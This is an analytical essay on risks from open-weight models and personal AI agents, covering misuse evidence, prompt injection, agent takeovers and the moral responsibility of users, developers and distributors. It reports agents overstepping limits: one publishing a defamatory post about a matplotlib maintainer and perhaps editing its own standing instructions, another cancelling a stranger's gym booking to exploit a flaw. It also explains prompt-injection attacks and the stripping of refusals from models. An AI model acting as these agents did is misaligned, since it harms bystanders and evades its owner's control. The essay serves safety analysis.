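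None of these tests measures marginal risk. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but showing that would require comparing real attackers with and without the model. Skilled people can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find, as Axios points out in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), so the model adds least for them. It could add much more for people with modest skills. Axios also reports in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that security researchers worry that even the earlier GLM-5.2, which costs about half as much to run as comparable closed models, made advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain.

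For now, hardware limits how many people can misuse large local models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up about 160 GB at 4 bits each, too much for a gaming graphics card's memory. A criminal group can rent a server or buy a workstation with enough memory, but a bored teenager probably can't do either.

An exploit is also only part of an attack. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example from Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The result is alarming, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and make money from the files. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that if the dire predictions about models like Mythos were right, the release of GLM-5.3 should already have caused visible damage,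 and that there was little public evidence of any. A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for what is coming.

That wave is poor evidence against local models in particular. Security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and reported them to be fixed, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). The best-documented AI-assisted attacks also involved a hosted model. In 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used it against about 30 targets. There seems to be no comparable public account of a major attack that used a model running on the attacker's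 own hardware.

Defenders also benefit from these models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). A volunteer who maintains one of those projects can use the model without any company's permission. *when guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes technology safer and cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as a case where open models made defence easier.

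Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast they can act. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs one machine that hasn't installed it yet. Companies with security teams may come out ahead. Small firms, hospitals with old equipment and people who never update their routers may not, and they had no say in the release. Two weeks is very little time to repair anything on this scale, although the delay did set a useful precedent. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a detached observer.)

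GLM-5.3 now adds much less risk than it once did, because someone who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, gains little from also having GLM-5.3. Each later model of about this strength will likewise add almost no risk, even though attackers as a whole are much better equipped than they were in the spring. Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk and focus on securing computer systems, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

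### Why private use leaves so little evidence

Anthropic could describe the two 2025 attacks because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. When a model runs on the attacker's own machine, no company sees the requests, and the attacker controls any logs and has good reason to delete them. Nobody can reliably identify the model from the phishing email or broken server that the victim sees. Investigators may never ask which model a fraudster used, since they can usually prove the fraud without knowing.

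The public record over-represents hosted models because their providers report the misuse they see, and it would do so even if criminals used local models more often. In an invented example, investigators identify the AI tool in one of every 1,000 frauds committed with a local model and one of every 20 committed with a hosted model. If there were 10,000 frauds with local models and 1,000 with hosted models, the record would show 10 local cases and 50 hosted ones. Hosted models would account for five times as many known cases, despite being used in a tenth as many frauds.

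The shortage of documented cases therefore doesn't prove that open release is safe, though it is some evidence. A disaster that shut down hospitals or payment systems would be hard to miss whichever model had caused it, so Lambert can take some reassurance from its absence. But a steady rise in ordinary fraud would go unnoticed among billions of dollars of existing losses.

People who warn about open release can point to capability tests, thousands of modified models and hundreds of applications that look malicious, but none of these shows that anyone has been harmed. Their warning is an empirical claim only if some observation could count against it.

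Better evidence is possible without monitoring anyone's home computer. Police who seize a suspect's machine could record whether it held a modified model, as the Wisconsin investigators in effect did. Companies that clean up after break-ins could report signs of automated attacks. Researchers could compare fraud losses or attack volumes before and after a major release, though hosted models improve at the same time, which would make the release's effect hard to isolate. Until someone collects such data, estimates of how much a model raises the chance of fraud or hacking will rest mostly on laboratory tests and judgment.

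### Biological and chemical weapons

The lack of data is a bigger problem for weapons that could kill thousands of people. Suppose 100 people want to cause an epidemic, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a local model raises that to 2 in 10,000. If each success would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 1,000 expected deaths. No experiment could detect such a small change in the chance of success, and a long period without an attack would be almost no evidence about it either.

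*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major biological, chemical or cyber attack with AI. It notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen. These predictions concern the form of an attack, so they don't help estimate its likelihood.

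Chemical attacks usually reach fewer people than a contagious disease could. For both kinds of weapon, information is only one obstacle, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, handle them without being hurt or noticed, and produce something that works outside a laboratory. A model can explain a step but can't supply the ingredients, so controls on what people can buy still work when the model has no constraints. OpenAI's worst-case test suggested that gpt-oss added little in biology to what other open-weight models offered, but that result is more than a year old and open to the objection that the baseline of available models keeps rising.

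## Harm that the user did not intend

A personal agent can also hurt other people when its owner means no harm. The owner may give a careless instruction, the agent may make a bad choice, text from an outsider may redirect the agent, or someone else may take over the machine. In each case, the agent can harm others only if it has some way to affect them, such as a mail account, a public blog or a login to a shared service.

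### Careless instructions and bad choices

A careless instruction can cause harm when the agent acts on a guess about what the user wants instead of asking. In February 2026, Taipei Times (2026) carried an AFP report about a man named Luo who told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent soon began screening potential dates for him on a site he hadn't mentioned. No one seems to have been harmed much, but the people it screened could have spent time on someone who wasn't looking for a partner.

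The same report described a popular dating profile that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent. This was probably deliberate, since an academic quoted in The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans* thought a human had linked an agent to a fake account with her pictures.

An agent can also carry out a reasonable request in a harmful way. This can happen only if the agent has access to a harmful method and nothing stops it from using that method. Such cases are hard to distinguish from carelessness, because every instruction leaves things out. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant table wouldn't normally tell it not to cancel other diners' bookings.

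Stating the limits explicitly helps, but the agent may lose them. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the framework summarizes the older part, a step called compaction. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Summer Yue, the Meta employee whose agent tried to delete her email, wrote that during compaction "it lost my original instruction". The harm in that case was limited to her own inbox, but an agent could lose an instruction not to write to clients in the same way.

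### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because the model receives the owner's request and any email or web page the agent has opened as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark which part came from the owner, but the model sometimes follows instructions in the other parts anyway.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward a client's tax records to an outside address. If the model follows that line, a client who has never heard of the agent loses control of those records. The attacker needs a way to get text to the agent, a model that follows it, and a tool that can carry out the instruction. Jin and colleagues describe this as a threat "through" the agent as well as to it. They also warn that injected text can survive in stored sessions and affect later conversations with other people.

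Safety training makes some of these attacks much harder. *ClawGuard* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in web pages and local files were largely ineffective against models with strong safety training, which often recognised and rejected them. Attacks through add-on skills or a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools still worked well, because the resulting actions looked consistent with the user's request. External checks on the agent's actions substantially reduced the success of these attacks on every model tested and nearly eliminated it on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

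That is reassuring for someone whose agent calls a strong hosted model, but less so for the owner of a small local model, which is likely to be easier to redirect.

Even a strong model can't be relied on to resist every injected instruction. If a model ignores 99% of them and an attacker makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one wording will often reject similar ones, so the true chance would be lower. But if the agent has no tool that can send information out, it can't forward the client's file, no matter how many injected instructions the model follows.

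External checks have gaps too. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a layer of human approval improved on OpenClaw's own defences, but the layer's pattern-matching rules still missed some disguised commands and sandbox escapes. *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of 120 attack scenarios for personal agents, found that safety depended on the framework and the setting as well as the model. An owner may therefore learn little from a model's good score in one framework about how it will behave in another.

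An outsider may be able to give an agent a harmful instruction openly. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, invented an emergency and asked it to spread defamatory claims about a named person. The agent emailed its full mailing list and others, and tried to post the claims on Moltbook. Other researchers complained about the spam. The attack relied on the agent believing the impostor, so a confirmation request sent to the real owner's phone would probably have stopped it.

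### When someone else takes over the machine

An intruder who takes over the machine can do harm without persuading the model of anything. The intruder needs only a way in, such as a control page left open to the internet, and an agent that holds credentials for other services. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Krebs on Security that exposed OpenClaw control pages could reveal every credential the agent used. With those, an attacker could impersonate the owner to their contacts, join ongoing conversations and copy months of private messages and attachments.

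Most of the people in those conversations never chose to use an agent. They may also be slow to learn of the attack. O'Reilly said an intruder could filter or alter what the owner sees, so a warning from a puzzled friend might never reach the owner.

Refusal training offers almost no protection here, because the intruder can use the stolen credentials without running the model. Closing the control page to outsiders and giving the agent fewer credentials are much more effective.

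### The matplotlib case

The best-documented case of an agent harming a stranger involves matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain the library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. One volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the project had been struggling with poor code from AI agents. It had adopted a rule that any new contribution must involve a human who understood the changes.

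In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib. According to Willison, it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label matplotlib reserves for newcomers to the project. Shambaugh closed the proposal, a routine step.

The agent then researched him, including by searching the internet for personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, it accused him of prejudice and insecurity, claimed that he had rejected the code because AI threatened his value, and used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite. It also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the public discussion of its code.

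A second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), proposed documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. Their account, which Shambaugh published with his analysis, describes an agent with very little supervision. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog often so they could follow its progress. When it reported a comment from someone, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, and that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". They left it running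 for six more days and didn't explain why. Their apology began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

They also published the file that set the agent's personality. It opened with a description of the agent as important and a "scientific programming God", followed by instructions to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and support free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained none of the usual tricks for defeating a model's safeguards, and Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary it was.

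Nobody outside can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cites two long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and the apology, which a troll would be unlikely to write. He also found that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night.

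That pattern is good evidence that a program was running, but the operator could still have sent it a short message. Only the operator had the logs that could settle the question. Shambaugh's odds are his own judgment, and he was the target, but he is careful and gives the evidence on both sides.

Within the 75%, it is unclear who wrote the combative lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that look human, and others read like AI. OpenClaw's default personality file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the agent added that line, it changed the standing instructions that are supposed to keep it in check. Making the file read-only would have prevented that.

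This agent ran on unmodified models. The operator said they switched between several models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That precaution makes sense only for hosted models, which presumably kept their built-in constraints. The switching also weakened any monitoring that depended on seeing the whole pattern. The case shows that loose control by an owner can lead to harm even when nobody has removed a model's refusals.

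The operator had isolated the agent so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. It ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps its programs apart from the real one) and had its own accounts, but these measures did not protect Shambaugh.

Shambaugh suffered fairly little harm because he recognised the author as an AI and had the time and skill to publish a reply. But The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. The technology site Ars Technica then published invented quotations from him, which its reporter had produced with AI, and apologised. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026) says that he lost a great deal of privacy by coming forward. Someone with less experience of AI, or with an employer less willing to check, could have suffered much more.

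### The gym waiting list

The harm in another case was smaller, but the agent caused it more directly. An Australian man, whom ABC News called Andrew, asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent got round the gym's restrictions and reserved places months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the place of the first customer on the list. This moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to restore the other customer, but it couldn't.

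Andrew's request contributed to the result, since he could move up only if someone else moved down or dropped out. But he asked whether this was possible and did not ask the agent to do it. The agent caused the harm by testing the flaw on a real person's booking.

The details come mainly from Andrew and from his agent's messages. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age notes that many readers doubted him. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, treated the report as a serious warning, but ASD (2026) relies on the ABC's account and doesn't independently confirm it.

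A better model might have refused. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually reject this kind of behaviour. Willison identifies the model in this case as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about six months old by then. But Steinberger has an obvious interest in blaming the model rather than his framework. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also discusses the case alongside a series of tests in which newer agents from the leading laboratories resorted to hacking and deception too.

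ASD recommends that a human approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other users. That would have worked here only if the request for approval had been clear. Andrew might not have realized from a technical command that another customer was about to lose a place. The surest fix was in the gym's software, which should have let customers cancel only their own bookings.

### Unwanted messages and a contributor's account

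An agent can cause accidents through simple actions. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest and then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), OpenClaw sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. A friendly text message would not trigger a refusal, but a limit of, say, five messages an hour would have contained the problem.

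The cause of such harm can be hard to identify. In May 2026, volunteers on Fedora, a version of Linux, found an agent working under a contributor's account. It reassigned bug reports in bulk to that contributor, although he maintained none of the software concerned. It also persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Fedora's installer, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a summary of an article by the news site LWN. The contributor told the project that someone had stolen his credentials, It's FOSS reports. If he is right, this was an account takeover rather than an unsupervised agent making bad choices. The volunteers lost the same time either way, and revoking the account's privileges worked without the project knowing which had happened.

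### Built-in or external constraints

The table compares what each protection would probably have done. The comparison is a judgment based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun these incidents with different settings.

| Incident | Approval before acting | Fewer permissions | Isolated machine | A model that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib attack | Yes, if the operator read the draft | Partly; a private work log could have replaced the public blog | No; the agent already had one | Yes, but the models used did not |
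| Gym waiting list | Yes, if the prompt made the effect clear | Yes, if the agent could book but not cancel | No | Yes; newer models might |
| Flood of messages | Yes | Yes, without permission to send | No | Unlikely |
| Impostor's libel (experiment) | Yes, if the request reached the real owner | Yes, without access to the mailing list | No | Possibly |
| Takeover through an open control page | No; the intruder may be able to approve actions | Limits what the intruder gains | Only if outsiders can't connect to it | No |

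External constraints, especially limits on what an agent can send, publish or cancel, prevent more unintended harm than built-in ones. They work whether the cause is a vague request, a bad choice or an injected instruction, because none of these can hurt anyone until the agent acts. Much of the damage came from ordinary acts such as sending a text, which refusals would not have prevented. Built-in constraints are still a useful second layer, especially against instructions hidden in web pages. They matter most when the owner has turned off approvals, but a modified model may no longer have them.

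But external constraints depend on the owner's effort, and owners have more reason to protect themselves than to protect strangers. The matplotlib operator protected their own data but told the agent not to ask before replying to other people. If the agent had asked for approval, they would have given it without checking the reply. For an owner like that, removing the agent's ability to publish would have been more reliable than requiring approval each time, though the owner would have had to choose that too.

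People affected by an agent can set some limits themselves. Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the library, and a simple check would have protected the gym's other customers from any agent or person who tried the same thing. These protections work no matter how the owner sets up the agent. But they can't prevent every harm, and Shambaugh had no way to stop an agent from publishing on a site it controlled.

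## Moral responsibility of users, developers and distributors

When a local assistant harms a stranger, several people have usually contributed. A developer trained the model, someone else may have altered it, a distributor hosted it and a user ran it. To work out what each of them owes the victim, it helps to distinguish between causing the harm, being to blame for it and having a duty to repair it.

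In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver caused the death but isn't to blame for it. Even so, he would seem callous if he shrugged it off, and he owes the family at least an explanation. People can also be to blame for taking a risk that causes no harm, like a drunk driver who gets home safely or a developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model that nobody happens to misuse. And people can owe repair for harm they didn't cause, as when a parent pays for a window that a small child broke. Courts have their own rules about who must pay, which need not match these moral judgments.

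### When someone is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias explains that a person is usually considered responsible for something only if they had suitable control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had other acceptable options. Responsibility for harm from an assistant therefore depends on whether a person could have affected what happened, whether they foresaw it or should have foreseen it, and whether they had a reasonable alternative.

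Matthias uses these conditions to divide responsibility between the maker of a machine and its operator. The operator can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, and this gives them control of it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns their house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

Someone who removes a model's refusals can hardly complain to the developer about the harm that results. But they might give the altered model to someone who thinks it is unaltered. Even an unaltered assistant has much vaguer documentation than a simple product such as a candle, because its developer can't list everything it will do.

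### Whether anyone is responsible for what an agent does

Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some machines to be justly held responsible for what they do. He imagined a robot dog that continues to learn after its sale. It learns to gallop because this saves its battery, then gallops around a flat and injures a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the child's parents may have had no reason to expect it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

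Deliberate misuse leaves no such gap, since a fraudster knows what the assistant is doing and wants it done. The argument applies better to accidents. A downloaded model's weights don't normally change as it runs, but an agent accumulates stored history and may edit its own standing instructions, as the matplotlib agent perhaps did. Its behaviour can then drift from anything its developer tested or its owner wrote.

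But an owner can control an agent without being able to predict it. Someone who doesn't know what an agent will write can still block it from publishing. The parents in Matthias's example had no similar setting to stop the robot from galloping, although they could have switched it off when the child was in the room.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the responsibility gap is. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them into those who doubt that it exists, those who accept it but aren't worried, and those who think it is a real problem. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps.

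Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He is concerned with answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In one of his examples, an engineer's software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up, and the car's owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both the engineer and the owner are answerable for it. Kiener quotes the philosopher Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", so a second wrongdoer doesn't reduce the responsibility of the first.

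Kiener admits that a victim can't practically demand answers from dozens of people, and that it would be unfair to single out a few. Critics may object that an explanation is no substitute for blame. Kiener replies that people can still blame anyone whose answers reveal a fault, and challenges his critics to show what else is missing.

A simpler problem with local assistants is that the victim has to find someone to ask. The matplotlib operator stayed anonymous, and a fraudster is unlikely to come forward. Several people may be answerable in Kiener's sense even though the victim can't identify any of them.

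### The case for blaming only the user

The argument that the user alone is responsible has three premises:

1. The user chose the harmful act.
2. The user deliberately removed the constraint that would have prevented it.
3. A free choice breaks the chain between the developer and the harm.

The conclusion fits how people usually assign blame. They blame the arsonist rather than the match company, partly because they respect adults as responsible for their own actions. If suppliers were held responsible for everything their customers did, few would sell anything useful.

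But users don't always choose the harm. The matplotlib operator chose to run an agent with little supervision but, by their own account, did not choose to have it attack a volunteer. When a model encourages a lonely person towards violence, the person does choose to act, but the model helped form that choice. Even when a user chooses freely and is therefore responsible, someone else may also be responsible.

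The claim about deliberate removal is weaker still. Tse and colleagues divide the people who may misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Ordinary users can download a model altered by someone more skilled, so many users of modified models have removed nothing themselves. Some may not know that anything is missing, because the model came with an application they installed. Others may have weakened the refusals by accident when they fine-tuned a model for their work. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, warns that standard tests often miss this kind of damage. Deliberate removal doesn't prove bad intent either, since a novelist may remove constraints to write a thriller.

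Most of the disagreement is about whether a user's free choice to misuse an assistant clears its developers and distributors of blame. Suppose someone lends a ladder to a neighbour, who uses it to commit a burglary. The lender is to blame if the neighbour had told them the plan, but not if they thought the neighbour wanted to clean the gutters. The burglar chose just as freely in both cases and only the lender's knowledge differed, so the burglar's free choice does not clear the lender of blame on its own.

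Developers know less than the lender who heard the plan, but they do know of some possible misuses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) quotes Meta's statement to the US government that its policy for the open-weight model Llama 2 "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Meta must have considered those uses in order to prohibit them.

Predicting that some of a million strangers will commit fraud is different from knowing that one particular person will. Knife makers can predict that some buyers will stab people, and hardly anyone blames them. General foresight seems to justify blame only when combined with another factor, such as when the possible harm is extreme, the product makes the harm much easier to cause, or the maker ignored an easy way to reduce it.

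### The case for blaming the developer too

Open-weight developers can meet all the conditions for blame. They control the weights until release, they can foresee misuse, and they could release the model more safely.

The case is stronger because release is permanent. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as CFG puts it, so developers have to get the decision to release right the first time. Casper and colleagues add that the lack of central monitoring makes it harder to study the risks and weigh them against the benefits, so developers also learn less from earlier releases. Release may also affect other companies, since attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

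Developers also have options between full release and no release. Tse and colleagues list staged release, access for vetted researchers and downloads limited to approved users. They recommend full release when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered copies, restricted or staged release when the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, and no release when a model crosses one of their "red lines".

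The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which released the model, helped write the framework, so it is praising its own decision. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, say the same model came out "without meaningful safeguards". Both descriptions can be true, since a delay helps defenders prepare but doesn't protect the copies people download afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a later version of CFG's report, ends with the stricter principle that nobody should release a model they can't release safely.

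Developers can reply that the benefits of open weights justify the risk. Open weights help defenders and independent researchers, and they let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. If those benefits are large enough and a restricted release would have lost them, the developer had no reasonable alternative and isn't to blame. But the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed. For example, a release might improve a hospital's software and also help a fraudster take a pensioner's savings. Even a justified release can therefore leave the developer with a duty to explain its decision and perhaps to help repair the damage.

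A developer can also argue that someone else would have released a similar model anyway. CFG gives a 2025 example in which Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Anthropic also expected other models to eventually match the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview.

The availability of other models is a good reason to doubt that any one release makes the world much more dangerous, but it doesn't completely excuse the developer. Kiener considers a car crash caused by a fault in the driver's settings, where a fault in the backup software would have caused the crash if the settings had not. Only the driver is answerable, because only the driver's settings contributed to the crash. By the same reasoning, a victim can demand an explanation from the developer whose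 model the attacker used, even if other models would have worked just as well.

The first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability bears the most responsibility. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it could argue at most that it had brought the danger forward by some months, whereas a developer that releases an equally capable model now can argue that such models are already available.

Finally, a developer can point to the modifiers, distributors and programmers who come between it and the victim. Their involvement makes it harder for the developer to foresee any particular harm. But if Kiener is right, a long chain adds people who are answerable without excusing those at its start. He also argues that people's duties depend on their roles. A developer should test the model and choose a suitable form of release, a distributor should deal with dangerous uploads that it knows about, and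 a user should supervise the agent. A developer that did its part has much less to apologise for than one that left all the precautions to the user.

A developer's responsibility for misuse depends on the harm. Older models already write good scam emails, so the developer of a new model that can also write them bears little responsibility for fraud. It bears far more if its model is the first to let unskilled people break into hospital networks.

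### Modifiers and distributors

People who remove a model's refusals know what they have removed, and they decide whether to publish the result. Their usual defence is that the model has no harmful purpose. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker (2026) that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer, 11 November).

That may be an accurate description of the model, but modifiers should also consider whether they could have changed less. A security tester needs a model that will discuss software flaws, but not one that will also help with a bomb. Andrew Arditi, a researcher who helped discover how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, reports that he wants researchers to find ways to customise models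 without removing every safeguard.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering modified models to everyone. A novelist who alters a model and keeps it at home endangers hardly anyone, but takes on much more responsibility by uploading it, because others may download it for any purpose.

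Much of this public supply is on Hugging Face. The company forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of ConductAtlas' independent archive of website policies. Yet Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised missing safeguards, and that many more remain.

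Hugging Face removes some unrestricted models. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for offensive hacking. But it left up other unrestricted models from the same uploader, including another altered GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. It also left up a model from another uploader, which its makers describe as built for offensive cybersecurity and claim to have tested on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

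Most of the 6,500 models may not break the rule, because a modifier can remove a model's refusals without designing it for attacks. GitHub draws a similar line for code. It allows code that can serve both attack and defence if people use it for security research, and writes, "We assume positive intention". For AI projects that might produce sexual images without consent or extremist propaganda, GitHub considers the context, including how the author has configured and marketed the project. Anyone can read a project's description, but an uploader can easily evade a test based on marketing by deleting a boast about ransomware without changing the weights.

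Hugging Face has a stricter rule for child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. Uploaders must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could help someone generate either, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which labels this as a rule for Australian users. The rule applies whatever the uploader's purpose. Someone who removes all of a language model's refusals and adds no other protection has done little to minimise the risk of terrorist propaganda. If Hugging Face applied the rule strictly and to everyone, it would probably have to remove many modified models.

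In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a Hugging Face staff member, told someone who ran an application on the site that, as its provider, they were responsible for keeping it within the law even if they didn't control how people used it. Hugging Face is in a similar position, because it can't control a model that someone has already downloaded, but it decides whether others can download it.

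A model removed from one site can reappear on another. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face after another site deleted them. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his program available if platforms began to remove modified models. Removal also affects honest users, and Woodward agrees that security professionals can use these models for defence. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

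No distributor can examine every upload closely, so it would be unreasonable to blame Hugging Face for every harmful model it has missed. But if a model's description advertises attacks and the company leaves the model up after a journalist has asked about it, the company has made a choice and owes the public a reason.

### A rule based on control and knowledge

Many of these disagreements would be easier to settle under a simple rule that people are responsible for a harm to the extent that they could control it and knew about the risk. Four cases show where this rule works and where it needs correcting.

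A fraudster who uses a modified model to send fake bank emails knows what will happen and controls every step, so the fraudster is to blame and should repay the victims. The developer knew only that some users would commit fraud, and could have done little to stop them except keep the model private, because the emails are ordinary writing. The person who modified the model made the fraud slightly easier and is somewhat more responsible than the developer.

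The matplotlib operator is harder to judge. They could have stopped the agent at any time, but they say they didn't know it was writing an attack. They didn't know because they had told the agent to respond to people without checking with the operator first. People should be responsible for what they would have known if they had taken reasonable care, because counting only actual knowledge would excuse this operator and give everyone who runs an agent a reason not to look at what it does. The operator had no excuse after the agent reported the angry reaction, because they then knew and left it running for six more days. They could also have taken the post down, which was the most obvious repair they owed.

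For the third case, suppose an older cousin installs a modified model on a teenager's laptop without saying that it is modified. The teenager asks for a harmless way to make a classroom smell awful. The original model would have warned that the mixture was dangerous, but the modified one gives a recipe without a warning, and several pupils end up in hospital. The teenager is to blame for the prank but not for poisoning anyone, since they had asked for something harmless and had no reason to expect that the warning was missing. Most of the blame belongs to the cousin, who knew about the change and could easily have mentioned it. The modifier's share depends partly on whether the download page made the change clear. If the teenager had asked how to injure a classmate, their ignorance of the missing refusals would matter much less, because they would have known that the act was wrong.

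The fourth case is a developer that tests the worst altered version of its model before release. Under the simple rule, which counts only what people actually knew, testing perversely makes this developer more responsible than a competitor that never tested. Counting what people should have known solves this problem too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats tests of maliciously altered versions as necessary for assessing the worst an open-weight model could do, so a developer of a highly capable model can't plead ignorance if it skips them.

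The developer's responsibility then depends on how it responds to the result. If the altered model turns out to be no more dangerous than what people can already download, the developer has a good defence against blame for the harms it tested for, though like the lorry driver it may still owe victims an explanation. It has no such defence for harms it could have foreseen but didn't test for. If the test reveals a serious new danger and the developer publishes the weights anyway, it is more to blame than a developer that was merely careless. Its lack of control over the copies now is no excuse, because it had full control when it decided to publish.

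### Dogs, cars and lock-picking tools

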